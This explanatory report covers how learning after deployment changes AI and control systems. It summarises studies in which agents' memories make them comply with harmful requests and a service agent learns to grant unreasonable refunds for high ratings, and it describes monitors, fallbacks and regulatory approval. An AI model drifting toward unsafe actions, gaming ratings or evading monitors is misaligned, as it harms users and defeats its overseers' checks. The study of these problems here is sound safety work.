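How the harness presents examples can matter as much as their content. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful answers in several forms: as demonstrations to continue, as evidence, as the assistant's own history, or as tool output. On one susceptible Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of broad misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points. The difference persisted with unseen questions and across four prompt templates. Controls with a similar format and length showed that the harmful content was necessary but not sufficient. Other models reacted differently, so the size of the effect on this model doesn't predict the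 risk for others.

For an agent with a memory, a harmful note may therefore do more damage if the harness presents it as an example to follow.

### Agents that rewrite their memory and tools

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the bad examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change themselves through their own work. In one experiment, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. In another experiment, a program rearranged an agent's working steps over 20 rounds to improve the agent's coding score.

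They also wrote 40 short histories of customers and their ratings, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave these to seven models as memories. The main results were:

| What changed | Measure | Before or without it | Afterwards | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coding strategies | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Arrangement of working steps | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
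| Memories of customers | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The zero in the last row is a useful control, because the same models did nothing unsafe without memory. But the researchers wrote those histories to test for a particular failure, so 71.8% isn't an estimate of how often that failure happens in normal use.

The altered working steps looked harmless. The agent produced three answers independently and then combined them, but when combining them it sometimes favoured a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous. For the coding strategies, the safety instruction was for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that presentation matters, though neither change removed the problem.

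Changes can be gradual or sudden. When models trained on problems they had generated themselves, their safety scores fell steadily over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

A simulated service agent, by contrast, stayed stable for 50 rounds and then got much worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the agent's records support the researchers' explanation.

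The evidence about tools is weaker. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. The rate is high, but it doesn't show how much of the danger came from reusing the tool without a comparison in which agents do the second task from scratch. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

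### Questions before, during and after learning

These results suggest that the maker could test how a system behaves on matters unrelated to the task before, during and after it adapts. Suppose a language model plans the warehouse robot's routes and also answers messages from staff. A customer gives it high ratings for speed. The maker prepares questions about other matters, such as reporting a damaged parcel or admitting a mistake to a supervisor.

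The maker puts these questions to a copy of the system before the first attempt, and to a new copy after each attempt. If the original answered them, they would enter its memory and become part of its experience. Each copy needs the same memory, weights, tools and harness as the original. A single check at the end could show that conduct had changed, but checking after each attempt helps to find which one changed it.

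The maker also needs a control run with the same number of attempts and notes of similar length, but with neutral ratings. Here are made-up rates of bad answers:

| | Before | After five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings for speed | 2% | 11% |
| Neutral ratings | 2% | 5% |

Bad answers rose by 9 points in the first run and by 3 in the control, so the ratings account for about 6 of those 9 points, give or take chance variation. The specification still has to apply to the full 11%, because staff will receive those answers whatever caused them.

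The questions should include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard set of harmful requests, although their models had begun to answer ordinary questions harmfully. But Shao and colleagues saw refusals of harmful requests fall sharply. Some questions should also resemble the task in wording and format, because a system may behave badly only in contexts that resemble its training. Separate scores for each kind of conduct, and for ability and coherence, make it easier to tell what changed.

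Each learning run counts as one result, however many questions the maker asks after it, so bounding the failure rate at 5% again takes 59 runs with no failures. The bound doesn't cover questions the maker left out, or a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

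## Approving a system that will change after approval

Regulators must approve an aircraft or a medical device before anyone may use it, and they have traditionally approved a finished product. In aviation, the maker has to specify what the software should do, predict how it will behave, and verify this before the software goes into service. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that this may not be possible for a system that learns while it operates. Regulators can refuse such systems, approve the way a system changes as well as the system itself, or require it to stop learning before it goes into use.

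### The gaps in aviation

Some aircraft already adapt in a limited way, through a method called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate a separate group of controller settings for each combination of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and the flight computer picks the group that fits. Each group is fixed, so engineers can test it under the conditions they chose it for. But they can't prepare a group for every way damage might change an aircraft. A learning controller could find new settings after the damage.

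In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), NASA engineer Jacklin examined why the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight controller. The main standard for flight software, DO-178B (since updated to DO-178C), has no specific rules for software that learns. Jacklin reviewed 25 of its requirements and judged six to be harder for a learning system to meet. These six concern what the software must do, how to verify it, and what records to keep.

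Even specifying the requirements is difficult. For an ordinary controller, engineers can state how much stronger its corrections can get before the aircraft becomes unstable. A learning controller keeps changing the strength of its corrections, so this margin has no fixed value.

The maker also has to show that the controller learns the right settings soon enough, which in flight may mean within a few seconds. Stability proofs like the one for the drifting robot usually show only that the error stays bounded or shrinks eventually. Jacklin adds that these proofs depend on a model of the aircraft, which can become inaccurate if the aircraft is damaged. Jacklin also says that most engineers find the proofs hard to follow, so certification officials may not trust them.

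Simulation is the main alternative, but it can't cover every case. Trying five values for each of 20 unknown quantities, in every combination, would take about 95 trillion runs. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. Certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion for a system without a backup, and by the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion trials without a failure.

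Learning also makes backups harder to design. Engineers like to have two independently written programs calculate the same command, because a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning programs can reach the same goal in different ways, so they may disagree even when both are working properly.

Not everyone accepted that learning needs special treatment. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, cite an engineer named Santhanam, who pointed out that adaptive software always behaves the same way given the same inputs and starting state. That is correct, but a pilot may switch the learning on, or a computer may restart, at any point in a flight, so the maker can't ensure that the controller always starts from the state in which it passed its tests.

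Ten years after Jacklin's paper, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) listed essentially the same gaps, and the FAA still hadn't certified a learning flight controller.

### A learning controller on an F-15

NASA has flown a learning system with a pilot on board. In early 2006, its Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test whether a small neural network with 23 adjustable weights could help after a simulated failure. Engineers wrote the network's learning rule, whereas a meta-learning system acquires its rule through training.

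According to Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, the project tried to prove that the controller was stable, but the attempt was inconclusive. The engineers therefore assumed that the learning computer could send an extreme command at any moment, and they limited what such a command could do:

- The network could only add to the commands of a conventional controller, which ran on four redundant computers.
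- A "floating limiter" let the network's command change freely within a window. A command that pushed against the edge could move the window only slowly. If it pushed for too long, or reached an outer limit, the system switched the network off.
- A loads monitor estimated the forces at 40 places on the airframe and switched the network off if any of them exceeded its design limit.
- After a switch-off, the aircraft returned to conventional control over one second.

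The monitors ran 80 times per second. Even in the worst case, a wrong command was not allowed to jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. The floating limiter switched the network off 14 times.

These measures protected the aircraft, but they didn't make the network useful. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe tests in which the software froze one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position. Lower ratings are better, and anything below 4 counts as good:

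| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Neutral | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's rating improved from an initial 5 to 3 without help from the network, because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. If NASA had compared only the first flight with a later one that used the network, it would have attributed the pilot's improvement to the network.

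In two of Pilot B's flights, the network made the aircraft handle worse, and it rocked from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and found that one weight had caused most of the problem. It had grown because it reduced an unwanted link between roll and pitch, but it also distorted the response in roll. Increasing a second weight would have corrected the distortion. The network never did so because the engineers had set it to ignore small errors, as a safeguard against learning too much from them, and the errors in roll stayed below that threshold even while the aircraft was rocking.

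A later test used a failure that made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth reported in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network improved the stability margin in that case.

### Approving a range instead of a setting

Wilkinson and colleagues looked for a way to certify a controller like NASA's. Its settings can take infinitely many values, so nobody can test them all. Testers also can't know a test's correct output, because it depends on what the controller has learned by then.

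The study suggested moving much of the work from testing to mathematical analysis. The maker would have to prove that every setting within a stated range keeps the aircraft stable and controllable, and that the control error shrinks to nearly zero. The software would then keep the learner inside that range. The study excluded kinds of learning that are too hard to model, such as genetic algorithms. Its approach comes close to approving the way the system changes, since the proof covers every setting the learner may choose. The study is not FAA policy.

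More recently, Konatala, Müller and colleagues flight-tested a reinforcement learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, which belongs to the same certification category as large passenger aircraft (*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, 2024). They checked 11 of their 15 requirements. The four they didn't check included requirements for turbulence and engine failure, even though the controller was built to cope with unexpected faults.

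Konatala and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for civilian airspace. EASA, the European regulator, had published guidance on machine learning only for systems that assist people, not for more autonomous ones. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use, from "learning" AI, which does. None of this gives the maker of a learning controller an established route to approval.

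### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further. It can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, and the maker may later carry out the changes described in the plan without seeking approval again. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. FDA staff explained the previous edition in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Under both editions, a plan should have the same three parts.

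Take a made-up program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. At approval it finds 92% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. The maker wants to retrain it later for new types of scanner:

| Part of the plan | What it has to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Retrain for new scanners; find at least 92% of cases, with at most 10% false alarms |
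| Modification protocol | How the maker will handle data, retrain, test and release the update | Train on images from the new scanners; test on separate images from old and new ones |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | More hospitals can use the program; it may get worse on old scanners, which the test would detect |

Suppose the retrained version finds 94% of cases on the new scanners but only 90% on the old ones. That falls short of the required performance, so the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker can retrain it again or, in most cases, submit the changed device for a new review. Teaching the program to also find pneumonia would fall outside the plan, because the description doesn't mention it.

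A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. It applies only to the version of the device that the FDA approved it with. If the maker later makes a substantial change outside the plan, the FDA must approve the plan again. When another maker seeks approval by claiming that its product is equivalent to this device, the FDA compares that product with the version from before any changes under the plan. A series of small planned changes therefore can't gradually lower the standard for other products.

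Retraining every few months fits this scheme well, because the maker can test each new version before releasing it. Learning on the spot is harder to fit in. The guidance allows for automatic changes that differ between hospitals, but each change must follow the protocol and reach the required performance. If the program adapts to a hospital from 20 X-rays, those 20 can't show that it still works. By the zero-failure bound, supporting a claim that it misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs would take 59 new cases of collapsed lung without a miss.

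The maker could instead test the learning procedure at many hospitals before approval and include in the plan a limited range of settings the program may choose from. The evidence would then cover the procedure and wouldn't depend on a separate test at each hospital. The FDA lets each device's review team decide which changes are suitable for a plan, so the maker can't count on approval.

### The European AI Act

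The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed its conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had determined them and described them in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. The provider also has to document how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

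The wording covers changes to the system and to its performance, so a provider could try to describe a range of permitted behaviour instead of listing every update. That could work for a program with a few adjustable thresholds, but it would be much harder for an agent that writes its own notes, because the provider can't predict what the notes will contain or how the agent will use them.

Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. For example, a screening program might reject most applicants from one school and then learn only from the people the company hired. It would have no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so its first mistake could become permanent. To reduce this risk, the company could interview some applicants at random, whatever the program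 recommends, and train the program on those results too.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

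### Abilities that appear after release

Developers of general-purpose models mostly follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. They test a model before release, compare the results with thresholds for dangerous abilities, and publish a summary called a system card. Those tests can miss what the model learns later from long experience, as the recent gains on Epoch's board game suggest.

The frameworks deal with later gains mainly by setting rules for when to test again. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests with the best available software around the model, and a new assessment if a major change in how OpenAI offers the model makes the earlier assessment unreliable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic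 counted in months because it had no better measure of the improvements. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy, basing it on risk reports and safety roadmaps.

A new assessment helps when the developer adds a feature or when better techniques become available. But a customer's agent can learn a lot between two assessments without the developer changing anything. To test for this before release, a developer could give the model many attempts at a dangerous task, let it keep its notes, and publish the learning curve in the system card. A curve that is still rising at the end would be a reason to repeat the test with more attempts, or to limit how much experience customers' agents can accumulate.

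### A monitor with a fallback

If nobody can verify everything a system might learn, the maker can verify a simpler controller and switch to it when the learner gets close to danger. For the warehouse robot, this could work as follows:

1. The maker builds a fallback controller that does nothing but brake, and proves from which speeds and distances it can always stop in time.
2. The learner proposes its next movement.
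3. A monitor works out whether the fallback could still stop the robot after that movement, even if the learner did the worst possible thing before the fallback took over.
4. If so, the robot carries out the movement. If not, the fallback takes control.
5. The software pauses the learning and saves a record of what happened.
6. The learner gets control back only after someone has examined the record or restored an earlier version of its memory.

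The third step needs care because the robot may speed up before the fallback takes over. In the earlier example, the robot needed 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. Suppose the fallback takes 0.3 seconds to take over, and the learner is accelerating the robot at 2 metres per second squared. The robot would travel 0.69 metres in that time, reach 2.6 metres per second, and need another 1.69 metres to stop. The monitor would therefore have to act when the nearest obstacle is 2.38 metres away, compared with 1.6 metres if the robot kept a constant speed until the fallback took over.

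This protection doesn't depend on how fast the robot learns, because the monitor checks every movement. But it works only for dangers the monitor can calculate in advance. Nguyen describes the difficulty as knowing what to monitor and how to draw meaningful conclusions from it. A monitor that measures distances won't detect that the robot has stopped responding to staff requests, or that its behavior has changed in some other way unrelated to driving.

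For such problems the maker could monitor how often something goes wrong, but a system that learns in a few steps gives the monitor very little data. Suppose one bad lesson raises the robot's rate of failed deliveries from 2% to 20%. The next five deliveries still have a 33% chance of all succeeding. If the monitor uses the average of the last 50 deliveries, 45 of them would at that point be from before the change. The maker could set off the alarm at the first failure, but a robot whose failure rate is still 2% would then trigger it in about 10% of all runs of five deliveries, and the alarm would still come after the first harm.

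Limiting how quickly the system may change, as the floating limiter did, gives a monitor more time but also slows useful learning. A controller may have to change its commands abruptly to respond correctly to sudden damage, and a limiter can't distinguish such a correction from a fault.

The fallback may also be unsuitable for the new situation. On the F-15, the conventional controller could take over because the failure was only simulated. After real damage, it might be unable to fly the aircraft, which is when the pilot would most need the learning controller. Braking is a poor fallback for a robot on a ramp that has become too slippery for it to stop.

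### Freezing the system

The simplest alternative is to stop the learning before the system goes into use. The product then stays as it was when it passed the tests, so ordinary test results still apply. Investigators can reproduce an accident, and a customer can't teach the system anything harmful. Nguyen warns that incorrect learning is worse than no learning, and Jacklin and colleagues advise engineers to use learning only where nobody can predict how the controlled system will behave.

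A frozen system can still have several tested settings to choose from, as with gain scheduling. But the amount of testing grows quickly with the number of conditions. With ten levels each of floor grip, load and aisle width, the robot needs 1,000 settings. Testing each one 59 times would take 59,000 tests, and a warehouse that differed in some other way still wouldn't have a setting.

The maker can also let the robot learn at the customer's site and then freeze it. Konatala and colleagues did something similar with one version of their aircraft controller, which learned a model of the aircraft, then trained its control rule, and then flew with both fixed. Freezing the robot makes it possible to test the exact policy the customer will use. After the robot's five attempts, 59 deliveries without a failure, which take about four hours, would bound its failure rate at that site at 5%, provided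 that conditions there stay the same.

Freezing a language-model agent's weights isn't enough to stop it changing, because much of its learning comes through its input. The operator would also have to keep the same version of the model and the harness, and erase the agent's notes after every job. The agent would then repeat mistakes it could have learned to avoid. It would still learn within each job from the documents and results it saw, and the operator couldn't prevent that without making the agent much less useful.

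A frozen robot also can't adjust when someone waxes the floor. Its owner has to notice the problem, take the robot out of service, and repeat the learning and the tests. That takes perhaps a day in a warehouse, which would be too long in a damaged aircraft, where the pilot may have only a few seconds.
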